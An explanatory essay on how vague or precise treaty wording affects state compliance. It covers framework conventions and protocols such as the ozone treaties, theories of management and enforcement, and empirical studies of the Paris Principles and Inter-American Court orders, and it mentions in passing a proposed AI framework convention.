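# Vague treaty wording, compliance and the staging of binding AI rules

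## What vague wording and framework treaties are

A treaty is a written agreement binding under international law. States negotiating one often choose between a draft that spells out what each government must do and by when, which few will sign, and a draft worded loosely enough for almost all of them to sign. They frequently take the loose draft and promise to add the detail later. Environmental diplomats have made this a standard technique. States first conclude a framework convention, a binding treaty that sets aims, institutions and general duties, and then negotiate protocols, which are further treaties under the convention that set specific duties. Governments have used the technique for the ozone layer, the climate and tobacco, and in September 2026 Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on artificial intelligence.

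Whether the technique works depends on what governments do about loosely worded duties in the meantime, and on whether the detail ever comes.

### Binding and precise are different things

Commentators often call a weak treaty "soft law", a label that combines several properties. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates three: obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is whether a commitment is legally binding. If it is, other states can bring legal claims over a breach, and a government may not drop the commitment just because its preferences change. Precision is how exactly a text states what each party must do and by when. Delegation is how much authority states have given third parties, such as courts, to interpret and apply the rules. Each property is a matter of degree, and drafters can in principle set its level independently of the others.

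Abbott and colleagues give examples of the combinations. Delegation is low in the four below, so they differ only in obligation and precision.

| | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| **Legally binding** | Montreal Protocol of 1987, on ozone-depleting chemicals | Vienna Convention of 1985, on the ozone layer |
| **Not legally binding** | Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation in Europe | Group of Seven, the informal club of large industrial democracies |

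The two ozone treaties, adopted two years apart, show the contrast. Article 2 of the *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* obliges its members to take "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer, but sets no quantity or deadline. The Montreal Protocol sets both. Its original wording, reproduced in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 2*, required each party to hold its consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so anyone with the figures can check the result. The text also had exceptions, but an exception with a numerical limit leaves much less to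 argue about than the word "appropriate". Producers, for instance, could exceed their 1993 limit by no more than a tenth of their 1986 output, partly to supply developing countries.

How much vagueness matters depends a good deal on delegation. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and is no more specific than that, yet American courts and agencies have built detailed precedent on it. The European Economic Community's original competition rules were also mostly imprecise, and European courts and regulators made them more specific over time. Few treaties have such a court. Abbott and colleagues point out that in most areas of international relations, governments themselves interpret the imprecise rules meant to guide their conduct.

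### How drafters loosen a duty

In *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, Linos and Pegram apply the drafting techniques to a single duty. If a treaty orders every member to destroy 1,000 tons of a dangerous chemical and one government destroys only 500, that government is clearly in breach.

If drafters replace the figure with "substantial quantities", a government that destroys 500 tons will say that is substantial, and a critic can't point to anything in the text that contradicts it. Drafters can also keep the figure and soften the verb, so that members "shall endeavour to" destroy 1,000 tons. The government then only has to try, and destroying half that amount looks like decent evidence that it did. Or drafters can keep both the figure and the verb and add "unless national security requires otherwise". The dispute is then about security instead of tonnage, and the government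 holds most of the relevant information. Linos and Pegram call these devices vagueness, options and caveats, and they call wording firm when it contains none of them.

Such phrases are common in treaties. Under the founding articles of the International Monetary Fund, members are to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies, with due regard to their circumstances. The 1992 climate convention requires each party to act against greenhouse gases, but only after considering its own development priorities. Drafters also combine several qualifiers in one obligation. Under the *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, parties must adopt appropriate policies, within their means and capabilities, against activities under their control "should it be found" that those activities do harm.

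Abbott and colleagues say that a soft verb or a condition weakens obligation, and that only loose terms weaken precision. Linos and Pegram group all three together because each lets informed people disagree about whether a state has done what it promised. The broader grouping is more useful for questions about compliance. Under it, vague wording is any text that leaves room for dispute over what counts as compliance.

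Vague wording differs from the formal exits that many treaties contain, such as reservations (declarations by which a state exempts itself from a clause on joining) and rights of withdrawal. A state has to invoke those openly and at a particular moment, whereas any member can rely on vague wording at any time without announcing it. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer forbids reservations, but its duties are so general that states would have little reason to make any.

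A precise rule can be less demanding than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues borrow an example from the legal philosopher Fred Schauer. Drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour won't slow down for a limit of 55, but they may well slow down for a sign reading "drive slowly".

### Full compliance with no effect

Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, distinguishes compliance from effectiveness. Compliance is conduct that matches what a treaty requires. Effectiveness is how far the treaty changes conduct or reduces the problem, compared with what would have happened without it. Simmons notes that a badly designed pollution treaty could have high compliance and little impact on pollution. Depth is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway, and participation is how many states join and which ones.

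In the earlier example of a duty to destroy 1,000 tons, suppose Country A had already hired a contractor to destroy exactly that much because its storage drums were leaking. It signs the treaty, destroys the 1,000 tons and complies in full, but the treaty had no depth for A and no effect on it. Country B had planned to destroy nothing. It signs and destroys 700 tons because of the treaty, but is in breach. An analyst who counts only compliance will rank A above B. Linos and Pegram report that some scholars think most treaties are like A's case, because states help to write the commitments and so promise only what they were already planning to do.

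Vague wording makes the counting even harder. If the duty were to destroy "substantial quantities", B could destroy 100 tons and call that compliance, and nobody could prove otherwise. Abbott and colleagues judge that many treaty provisions are so general that one cannot meaningfully assess compliance with them. A researcher who compares reported compliance under vague and precise clauses may therefore find high compliance with the vague ones simply because no state can clearly violate them. It is better to compare conduct, by checking whether states do more of what the drafters wanted when the wording is precise.

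### From framework convention to detailed law

Lawyers have no fixed definition of a framework convention, but Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*, finds a common pattern. The convention sets out objectives, broad commitments and a general system of governance, and leaves specific targets to parallel or later agreements. Matz-Lück warns that the form does not in itself make agreement easier or the result more flexible, because the ordinary law of treaties governs both framework conventions and their protocols.

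A framework treaty can include substantive duties from the start. States could join the 1976 Barcelona Convention, on pollution of the Mediterranean, only if they accepted two substantive protocols at the same time (Gehring 2007, *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*). The 1979 convention on long-range air pollution, the Vienna Convention and the 1992 climate convention, however, began without hard duties to cut emissions because the negotiators could not agree on any.

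The Vienna Convention shows the usual sequence for making a treaty. Negotiators first adopt a text, normally by consensus, which means that nobody objects strongly enough to block it. Adoption doesn't bind any state, so governments then sign the treaty, take it through their domestic procedures and deposit a formal ratification. The Vienna Convention was to enter into force 90 days after the twentieth deposit, and only for the states that had ratified. Within a year of that date, its members had to hold the first conference of the parties, the regular meeting that reviews a treaty and takes decisions under it. Most of the law-making happens at the conference from then on. The conference can use several instruments, and the important difference between them is whom they bind.

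| Instrument | What it does | How the parties adopt it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Adds specific duties in a separate treaty | At a conference, with the draft circulated six months ahead | Only members of the convention that ratify the protocol |
| Amendment | Changes the text of the convention or a protocol | By consensus or, failing that, by three-fourths of votes for the convention and two-thirds for a protocol | Only states that ratify the amendment |
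| Annex | Settles scientific, technical and administrative matters | By the same votes as an amendment | Every party that does not object within six months |
| Adjustment (Montreal Protocol) | Changes the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers | By consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of votes, including majorities of both developing and developed countries | Every party, including those that voted against |

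Governments must ratify protocols and amendments separately, which can take years. The Kyoto Protocol, the first protocol to the climate convention, took about seven years to enter into force. A 1995 amendment banning exports of hazardous waste from rich countries to poorer ones was still not in force in August 2006, according to Gehring. Annexes are quicker because states that don't object are treated as having consented. For that reason, some older treaties put their most important rules in annexes. The schedule to the 1946 whaling convention, for example, contains the limits on whaling. States noticed how much power this gave the conference, and Gehring finds that later treaties mostly restrict the quick procedure to technical details.

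The adjustment goes furthest, binding all parties six months after they receive formal notice of it, with no new ratification. Under the original rule in UNEP's text, a two-thirds majority could pass an adjustment if it represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The parties later replaced the consumption test with a requirement for majorities among both developing and developed countries. An adjustment cannot bring a new chemical under control, which requires an amendment.

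A meeting in Montreal in September 1997 produced both adjustments and an amendment to the protocol. The adjustments were to take effect for all parties six months after the United Nations notified them. The amendment needed ratification, and by Gehring's count it was in force for only 121 of the protocol's 188 members in November 2004, more than seven years later. As a result, members were bound by different rules.

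As of 2007, Gehring knew of no other treaty system that had copied the adjustment procedure. Gehring's explanation is that governments took an unusually small risk in giving up their veto in this case, because negotiators in 1987 knew the chemicals well and expected states to phase them out before long. Even so, the parties had passed every adjustment up to 2007 by consensus.

A conference can also take ordinary decisions that interpret the treaty or fill gaps in it. These are quick to adopt, but lawyers disagree about how binding they are.

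### Two claims that can both be true

Critics of loose treaties say that states obey vague duties less than precise ones, while defenders say that treaties which begin vague later acquire strong rules. *Protocols for the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2000), an article in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, states the defenders' premise that dividing a treaty's obligations into smaller, more manageable pieces advances its overall goal.

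Both claims can be true, because the critics are describing how a government treats a particular clause while it is in force, and the defenders are describing what the members do with the whole treaty over the years. The phrase "appropriate measures" may have led hardly any government to act in 1985, but governments still signed a precise protocol two years later.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state destroys 800 tons of the chemical a year under a precise duty and 100 under a vague one, so the critics are right that the vague duty achieves much less. Three states would sign the precise treaty and ten would sign the vague one. Over ten years, states destroy 24,000 tons under the precise treaty if nobody else joins it, and 10,000 under the vague treaty if it stays vague. But if eight of the vague treaty's ten members accept a precise protocol after five years, the total rises to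 38,000. The vague clause is still weaker throughout, but whether starting with it was a mistake depends on whether the protocol arrives, how soon, and how many members join it.

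## Theories of why vagueness weakens a treaty or helps it

How much harm a vague duty does depends partly on why governments break treaties. If most breaches are honest misunderstandings, drafters can prevent many of them by writing more clearly. But a government may want the text vague so that it can avoid the duty later, and it will then resist attempts to clarify it. Lawyers and political scientists have argued about this since the early 1990s, mostly as part of a wider dispute over whether treaties need penalties.

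### Breaches without bad faith

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that governments tend to keep their treaties. They think nobody can prove either this or the rival view, that states comply only when it suits them. They prefer their assumption because it is more useful to someone trying to improve compliance, and they also give reasons for finding it plausible. Officials have little time to weigh the pros and cons of every treaty again, so they follow the existing rule by default. States don't have to sign treaties that go against their interests. And officials, like most people, feel some obligation to obey the law.

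Most breaches must then have causes other than defiance. Chayes and Chayes propose ambiguous wording, limited capacity, and the time it takes to change an economy. Capacity matters because many treaties require governments to control what other people do. If a treaty calls for a 30 per cent cut in sulphur dioxide, the government has to pass laws, write regulations and enforce them on power stations and drivers, and many governments can't. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their annual consumption of chlorofluorocarbons. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to collect the figures. The duty to report was clear, so clearer wording would not have solved the problem.

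Their best example of ambiguity comes from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. Early-warning radars had to stand "along the periphery" of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, and it was debatable whether that counted as the periphery. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged the Soviets to build the next radar, at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. This time the Americans protested for years. The Soviets said the radar tracked objects in space, which would have exempted it, but they eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove it.

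Chayes and Chayes think that treaty members usually enforce rules by asking a suspected state to explain itself and examining each excuse. They offer money or expertise if the state says it lacks the means to comply, and they try to settle the meaning of disputed terms. Once the state has run out of excuses, it must either conform or break the rule openly, which even powerful states find uncomfortable. On this account, a vague clause delays compliance because the other members need time to remove the excuse it provides, but it doesn't make compliance hopeless.

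Chayes and Chayes don't recommend as much detail as possible, though, because detailed rules create loopholes. Lawyers tend to read a list as excluding whatever is not on it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, banned import quotas, but when American steelmakers wanted protection, the Nixon administration got Japanese producers to limit their own sales "voluntarily", so no official quota ever existed. By contrast, the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 has lasted well with very general wording. Chayes and Chayes suggest that a broad standard can work better than detailed regulations if there is some confidence in the people who will apply it. Such confidence is hard to have when governments apply the rules to themselves.

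They also defend loose beginnings, because states with little money or expertise can join a treaty whose first duties are light.

### High compliance with easy duties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, call this view the managerial school. They accept its finding that states mostly comply and that treaties rarely rely on penalties, but reject the conclusion that penalties are unimportant. They explain why with a story about school orchestras.

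High compliance with a treaty may only mean that its duties are shallow, because governments choose their treaties much as orchestras choose their music. If a school district cuts its music budget and rehearsals fall by 75 per cent, its orchestras may still make about as few mistakes as those in a district that made no cuts. That wouldn't show that rehearsals don't matter, because the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

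Downs and colleagues then use a model of two countries to show why deep duties need penalties. Without an agreement, each country charges the other a tariff of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if only the other cuts. The victim of cheating can punish it only by ceasing to cooperate. In their calculation, a threat to stop for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut. Larger cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. Even a threat never to cooperate again can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the payoffs and interest rate they assumed, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values.

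If states can't or won't punish each other much, we would expect them to sign treaties that require little, and then keep them. Downs and colleagues find many arms agreements like this. SALT II, the second strategic arms treaty between the superpowers, required real cuts in launchers and bombers, yet allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reports a test on 50 environmental agreements, only ten of which specified a sanction, a sanctioning procedure, fines or domestic enforcement. The correlation between the depth of an agreement and the strength of its enforcement was 0.74. This is good evidence that governments attach penalties to demanding treaties, but weaker evidence that the penalties change behaviour. Downs and his co-workers measured depth by how much behaviour had changed since each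 agreement was made, so a change caused by cheaper technology would also count as depth. Downs concedes that a clean test would compare deep agreements that differ only in enforcement, and that such pairs hardly exist.

Both sides cite the case of oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978 treaties limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and actual discharges were several times the limit. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water that ships pump overboard. Compliance became almost total. Chayes and Chayes stress that inspectors could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues agree, but add that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, and detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Neither side dwells on the fact that the earlier rule was already a precise numerical limit, but nobody could see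 what a captain did in mid-ocean. Precise wording helps other states recognise a breach only if they can also observe the conduct.

### Ambiguity on purpose

The managerial school lists ambiguity and bad faith as separate causes of breach, but Downs objects that governments may create the ambiguity themselves. Negotiators who can't settle an issue leave it open so that they can still announce an agreement, and a government that later doesn't want to act can use the unclear text as an excuse. Chayes and Chayes also describe negotiators papering over disputes with "a formula that can mean what each party wants it to mean". They disagree with Downs mainly about what happens next. If ambiguity were accidental, governments that discovered a misunderstanding should be keen to clear it up and find this fairly easy. Downs expects them to fail, because clarifying the term would reopen the dispute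 that made them leave it vague.

Clear terms don't guarantee honesty either. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined, which contributed to disputes over what Japan built on the Pacific islands it administered. But Japan also launched a cruiser 20 per cent larger than it had announced, which no reading of the treaty could explain. According to historians cited by Downs and colleagues, the United States failed to detect most Japanese violations, and domestic politics held it back from responding to those it knew about.

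Vague wording also makes punishment harder to use. If states retaliate whenever they suspect a breach, they will sometimes punish a state that has done nothing wrong, and it may retaliate in turn. Downs therefore argues that the less certain states are about violations, the more evidence they should demand before punishing. He is concerned with poor information about conduct, but a vague term causes the same problem even when everyone knows what a government did. The political scientists Jeffrey Staton and Georg Vanberg use a related mechanism in a model of vague court orders. Guzman (2003) lists formal treaty status, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring as ways to make breaking a promise worse for the state that breaks it, and by this reasoning precise wording is another.

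### Why states may want loose terms anyway

States that want to cooperate sometimes agree to vague terms even though these are easy to evade. Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that arrangements weaker in obligation, precision or delegation are sometimes the better solution to the problem states face. Such arrangements are easier to agree on, intrude less on sovereignty, and make compromise easier between states that want different things. They also help when nobody yet knows how a rule will work, because states can learn from experience before committing further.

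Vague wording postpones some of the work of negotiation, because somebody still has to decide later what the loose term means or negotiate the protocol that replaces it. Waiting helps if states disagree about facts, such as how dangerous a chemical is, since research may settle the question. More research may not bring them any closer to a deal if they disagree about who should pay. Soft texts can also obstruct stronger ones. Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that most writers treat hard and soft law as alternatives or complements, but that the two often work against each other. For instance, a government that dislikes a binding rule might promote a looser text in another forum and then cite it.

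Economists have a related idea, the incomplete contract, which leaves some future situations unregulated because the parties can't foresee them or agree about them. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) applies this idea to treaties. States may refuse to commit if they expect circumstances to change what they gain from the deal. A treaty of limited duration insures them against this, because they can renegotiate when it expires. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. Koremenos finds that states should use fixed terms more when uncertainty is greater and when they are more averse to risk, and less when fixed terms are costly. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* adds that existing institutions influence the choice.

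This argument supports vague wording less than it might seem to, because a treaty can be both precise and flexible. For example, it can require a cut of exactly 10 per cent and expire after five years.

The same is true of *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016), which models countries that both pollute and invest in clean technology. If a treaty could regulate both, most countries would prefer to stay out and benefit from the members' efforts. If it can regulate only emissions, members invest less, because a country that can cut its emissions cheaply will be pressed for larger cuts at the next negotiation. A long agreement reduces this problem by putting off that negotiation, but in the model only a large group will commit itself to one. A country that drops out may therefore leave everyone with a short agreement, which gives it a reason to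 stay in. Leaving investment out of the treaty can thus raise participation, though the limits on emissions remain exact.

Governments may also prefer loose treaties for reasons that have little to do with solving the problem. Downs suggests that they kept GATT's penalties weak because they expected to want to break the rules themselves in a bad recession. They couldn't specify the conditions in advance, and a general exception would have invited abuse. A low penalty discouraged routine cheating but still let a government break the rules if it accepted the penalty. *Rational design in motion* (Thompson 2010) found that uncertainty explained the flexible design of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol fairly well, but not the flexibility that states added afterwards, which came from bargaining power and disputes over who would bear the costs. Explaining why a treaty is flexible therefore requires looking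 at what the negotiators were trying to get, as well as at how uncertain the problem was.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the arguments about penalties and membership fit together. Suppose a state loses 10 by carrying out a duty, and loses 30 through retaliation and damage to its reputation if it is seen in breach. Other members recognise a breach with probability 0.6 if the wording is precise and 0.2 if it is vague.

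| | Precise wording | Vague wording |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of carrying out the duty | 10 | 10 |
| Expected penalty for a breach | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 |
| Cheaper course | Keep the duty | Break it |

With these values, a state complies with the duty if the chance of recognition is above one in three. The result also depends on depth. If the burden of complying were 20, the state would break the duty even if it were precisely worded. If the burden were 5, the state would comply under either wording, and a researcher comparing compliance rates would wrongly conclude that wording never matters.

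With the same numbers, the wording also affects which states join. A state that joins the precise treaty loses at least 10, and one that joins the vague treaty loses at least 6. A state that values membership at 8 will therefore join the vague treaty but not the precise one. The difference is larger for a state that lacks the capacity to carry out the duty. It can expect penalties of 18 under the precise treaty, so it will stay out unless it values membership at more than 18. Precise wording thus deters the states that Chayes and Chayes want to bring in and help.

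Suppose that 4 of 10 states join the precise treaty and each delivers 10 units of whatever the treaty is for, such as tons of pollution avoided. Together they deliver 40. The vague treaty gets 9 members, so it does better only if they deliver more than about 4.4 units each on average. That is possible even though they all break the duty, because a government may still do the easy part, or do enough to make an accusation hard to prove. If each delivers 3 units, the vague treaty achieves 27, and if each delivers 5, it achieves 45.

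The threshold rises with the number of states that would have accepted precise terms. If six had joined a precise treaty, each member of the vague one would need to deliver nearly 6.7 units. If the four willing states cause most of the pollution, the vague treaty's five extra members add little.

### Whether membership changes what states want

The example assumes that each government's wishes stay fixed. Some scholars, whom Downs calls transformationalists, think that membership changes them. In Downs's account, they argue that governments that keep meeting, deliberating and receiving new information come to want more cooperation than they did when they joined. On this view, a treaty should include nearly every state from the start, especially the reluctant ones. Its first duties should be soft, with few targets or timetables, so that joining requires little of a state. A near-unanimous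 voting rule then reassures new members that nobody will impose stricter duties on them. Transformationalists also think strong penalties would hinder this change, because states that fear punishment stop sharing information openly.

Chayes and Chayes give some support to the idea that interests can change. They write that governments making a treaty "explore, redefine, and sometimes discover their interests". Ministries argue with one another for months before a negotiation. The officials involved often have to run the agreement afterwards, so they have reason to think about the long term.

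Downs replies that governments do change their minds, but more often because prices or technology have changed. European governments banned oil-based drilling fluids for new offshore wells after companies had developed water-based substitutes. News of a danger also reaches states outside a treaty, through the media and campaign groups, so non-members' views should change too. Much deliberation also fails to produce agreement, as in the decades of talks between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus.

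The point about prices is less damaging than it looks, because companies may look for a substitute when a treaty has led them to expect regulation, in which case the treaty helped to cause the price change. Downs's stronger argument is about delay. If a treaty includes every reluctant state and needs near-unanimity to move forward, the most reluctant members determine how fast it does so. Downs asks how slowly European integration would have gone if France and Germany had begun with an agreement weak enough for Britain to accept. The alternative is to start with a strict treaty among a few states and admit others when they are ready. Downs reports that, in a comparison of 21 environmental agreements, those built this way achieved deeper cooperation. Downs accepts that the approach can fail in security matters, where a treaty that leaves out a few difficult states may achieve almost nothing.

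### What evidence would count against each theory

Each theory implies something that researchers could look for and fail to find.

| Theory | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Governments readily clarify disputed terms, and conduct improves after clarification or aid, without new penalties | Governments refuse to clarify, or ignore clear duties that they could easily carry out |
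| Enforcement | States keep deep duties only where others can detect a breach and make it costly | States regularly keep deep duties with no penalty in prospect |
| Soft law and incomplete contracts | Looser terms attract more members, and states tighten them as they learn more | Loose treaties attract no more members than precise ones, or stay loose long after the facts are clear |
| Transformation | Members of a weak treaty come to want stricter rules sooner than similar states outside it | Members and non-members change their positions together, for instance when a substitute becomes cheap |

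Comparing compliance under precise and vague clauses shows little on its own about whether precision improves compliance, because states choose the wording. If they write firmly only the duties they already expect to keep, precise clauses will have the better record even if precision has no effect. This false impression of influence is called a selection effect, and it can also arise because states choose which treaties to join. Selection can also make precise clauses look worse than they are, since negotiators may insist on exact terms where they trust each other least.

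## Statistical tests of whether clear wording is obeyed more

Selection can make firm wording appear to raise compliance when it has no effect. In an invented example, a treaty contains ten easy duties, which states carry out 90 per cent of the time, and ten hard ones, which they carry out 30 per cent of the time, whatever the wording. Negotiators write eight of the easy duties and two of the hard ones firmly, and the rest vaguely. A researcher will then find 78 per cent compliance with the firm duties and 42 per cent with the vague ones. Collecting data on more treaties won't correct the error if their negotiators also used firm wording mostly for easy duties.

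Linos and Pegram think that states tend to soften an agreement that asks them to change a lot. Sometimes a government words its own duty, as with climate pledges, and a precise pledge may only mean that it already planned to act. Much of the research on treaty compliance can't help here because, as Simmons notes, many researchers study the effects of ratification. That can show whether a whole treaty matters, but not whether one clause works better than another.

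Ideally, researchers would assign firm and vague wording to duties at random. Without such an experiment, they can look for a text in which something other than how hard the duties were to meet determined the wording, or they can measure that difficulty and control for it.

### Human rights agencies and a three-day drafting

Linos and Pegram studied a text that governments had almost no chance to dilute. In October 1991 the United Nations held a workshop in Paris for national human rights institutions, which are independent public agencies that typically hear complaints and advise on legislation. Hardly anyone expected it to produce a document. Fifty people from 35 countries came, few of them representing governments. They spent the first two days describing how their agencies worked, while four of them, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, drafted principles for designing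 such agencies. The workshop adopted the draft on the third day without debate. Two years later the UN General Assembly endorsed these Paris Principles unchanged and without a vote, and some observers suspect that many delegations didn't know what they were endorsing.

The Paris Principles are not legally binding. They mostly use "shall" for features that every agency should have and "may" for optional ones. They also leave out several features that the workshop had no time to discuss. Linos and Pegram listed 22 safeguards that make an agency more independent or more powerful. Eight have firm wording in the Principles, including a basis in law and the power to start investigations. Nine have vague wording, including the power to hear individual complaints and the exclusion of government representatives. The other five, such as protection against dismissal without cause, do not appear. A second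 legal scholar who repeated the sorting agreed on 21 of the 22.

The sorting depended a lot on who happened to do the drafting. The drafters mostly knew human rights commissions, which have several members and advise on laws. They knew much less about the ombudsmen common in Latin America, who are single officials that investigate citizens' complaints. Features typical of ombudsmen therefore tended to get vague wording or none.

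Linos and Pegram also checked whether the firmly worded features were easier to adopt. Agencies founded before the workshop had on average 63 per cent of the features that later got firm wording and 64 per cent of those that got vague wording. The two sets of features had been about equally controversial in Paris. In a later survey, 36 experts rated them about equally hard to implement, at 2.54 and 2.53 on a five-point scale. The experts thought the firmly worded features somewhat more important, but the Principles may have influenced their opinions by then.

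The main test covers the 71 countries that founded an agency after the workshop. It compares different features of the same agency, so a country's wealth or politics can't explain the result. Firm wording roughly tripled the odds that an agency had a feature, compared with not mentioning it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.2 to 4.5 times). The odds are the chance that an agency has the feature divided by the chance that it doesn't. Vague wording made no detectable difference, but its confidence interval runs from about 30 per cent lower odds to about 35 per cent higher, so a small effect in either direction is possible.

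In a further analysis of 62 of these countries, which controls for national characteristics, the probability that an agency had a feature was 0.55 if the Principles omitted it and 0.74 if they worded it firmly. The difference was larger in authoritarian states (0.42 to 0.81) than in democracies (0.60 to 0.73). Linos and Pegram explain this by arguing that authoritarian governments want credit for having a human rights agency but don't want a powerful one. Such governments have good reason to include the features that outsiders can easily check and leave out the rest.

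This reasoning suggests that vague wording could do harm. If a government has limited willingness to accept constraints, it may shift effort to the firm items and do less on the vague ones than it would have with no agreement. To test this, Linos and Pegram compared agencies founded before and after the workshop. The table gives the estimated probability that an agency had a given feature.

| | Firm wording: before | Firm wording: after | Vague wording: before | Vague wording: after |
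|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Democracies | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Authoritarian states | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

The fall from 0.64 to 0.44 in authoritarian states is weaker evidence that vague wording did harm than the evidence that firm wording worked. Different countries founded agencies before and after 1991, and the authoritarian figures come from only 30 of the 107 countries in the full data set. Omitted features also became rarer in those states, and the gap between the two declines is smaller than its standard error. The data are therefore consistent with vague wording doing no better than silence, but they don't establish that it did worse.

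Chile, which founded its agency in 2009, shows how a government can use a vague clause to reject the feature it recommends. Human rights advocates wanted the agency to hear individual complaints, as other agencies in Latin America did. A government minister replied that the Paris Principles did not treat this power as indispensable, and the agency never got it. If the Principles had not mentioned complaints, the government could not have cited them against the regional custom. Chile was a democracy by then, but Linos and Pegram think it acted more like an authoritarian state because of its recent dictatorship.

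This is probably about as close to an experiment on treaty language as real diplomacy will provide, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that there are only 22 safeguards, however many countries the data include, and Linos and Pegram calculate their margins of error by country, so the true uncertainty about wording is probably larger than it looks. They did examine each safeguard separately, though, and nearly every firm one that still had room to spread became more common. The second is that the firm safeguards were mostly features of commissions, so the data would look much the same if commissions had become popular for some other reason. Chile is some evidence against that explanation, since it abandoned its region's usual model and its president said that the new law strictly followed the Principles.

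Grading also encouraged governments to follow the firm wording. A network of human rights agencies gave an "A" to agencies with all the firmly worded features, and a good grade brought status and speaking rights in some UN bodies. Clear text makes such grading easier, but it might have achieved less without it. The data also cannot show how firm wording affects governments that never founded an agency. Linos and Pegram found tentative evidence that Pakistan, Iran and China might have founded one sooner if the firm recommendations had been looser.

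### Court orders and what judges don't know

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights hears cases against states in the Americas. When it finds a violation, it orders the state to make amends and later publishes reports on whether the state has carried out each order. In *Rational Remedies*, Staton and Romero (2019) used these reports to study 292 orders from 45 cases that the court decided between 2005 and 2009.

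The orders vary a lot in clarity, even within a single case. After killings in a Venezuelan prison, the court told the state to pay $75,000 for each of 37 victims. It also ordered a public apology within six months, but left some details open. Finally, it ordered a human rights training programme for police and prison staff, but said very little about what this should involve. Staton and Romero count the payment and the apology as clear and the training programme as vague. Their first coder knew the project's aims, so they had a second person code the clarity of the orders without seeing the compliance reports. The two coders agreed reasonably well.

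Staton and Romero found that states carried out 81 of 204 clear orders, or 40 per cent, but only 12 of 85 vague ones, or 14 per cent. States delayed or resisted 74 per cent of the clear orders and 96 per cent of the vague ones. After allowing for differences between cases and between states, Staton and Romero estimated that the odds of compliance were about six times higher for a clear order than for a vague one. That estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about two to nineteen times.

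The same selection problem arises here, because judges choose their words too. Orders to pay money are easier both to describe and to carry out than orders to reform a police force. The fairest comparison is therefore between orders of the same type. Orders to investigate a crime allow this comparison, because about half of them were vague. In a Brazilian case the court simply told the state to investigate the facts, while in the Venezuelan case it told the state to protect witnesses, give the victims' relatives access to the proceedings and publish the outcome. Staton and Romero allowed for the type of order and report that clear orders were still obeyed more.

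States with well-run bureaucracies also complied more, which supports Chayes and Chayes's view that some governments fail to comply because they lack capacity. Even when orders were clear, states failed to comply 60 per cent of the time. The court has been notoriously unsuccessful in getting states to investigate their own soldiers and police.

Staton and Vanberg's 2008 model offers an explanation for why judges write vague orders even if such orders are obeyed less. In the model, a court wants to change a policy that the government would rather keep. The court first chooses how clear to make its order, and the government then decides how far to depart from it. The public punishes defiance more when the order is clear, which pushes the government towards what the court wants.

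But the government knows better than the court how to turn an order into a result. A detailed order keeps the government from using this knowledge, and the details may be wrong. The less a court knows about how to achieve the result, the vaguer its order should be, even though it expects a vague order to be obeyed less. The model also predicts that a court will write more clearly when the government's aims are further from its own, since it then needs to put more pressure on the government.

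An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. A police training programme is worth 10 if it is well designed and 2 if not. If the court writes the curriculum, the state carries out the order with probability 0.6. If the court just asks for a programme, the state designs a good one but carries out the order with probability 0.3. The vague order is worth 3 on average. The clear order is worth 6 on average if the court's curriculum is good and 1.2 if it is bad, so the court should write the curriculum only if it has more than a 37.5 per cent chance of getting it right.

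Staton and Romero tested this by separating easy tasks, which a reasonable person could do without policy expertise, such as paying damages, from hard ones, such as changing a law or running a programme. As the model predicts, the court was much less likely to write clearly about the hard tasks. If difficulty affects compliance only by making orders vaguer, the estimated probability of compliance is 0.65 for easy tasks and 0.47 for hard ones. If difficulty can also affect compliance directly, the estimates are 0.78 and 0.37, and the estimated effect of clarity shrinks. So a good part of the gap in compliance probably comes from how hard the tasks are.

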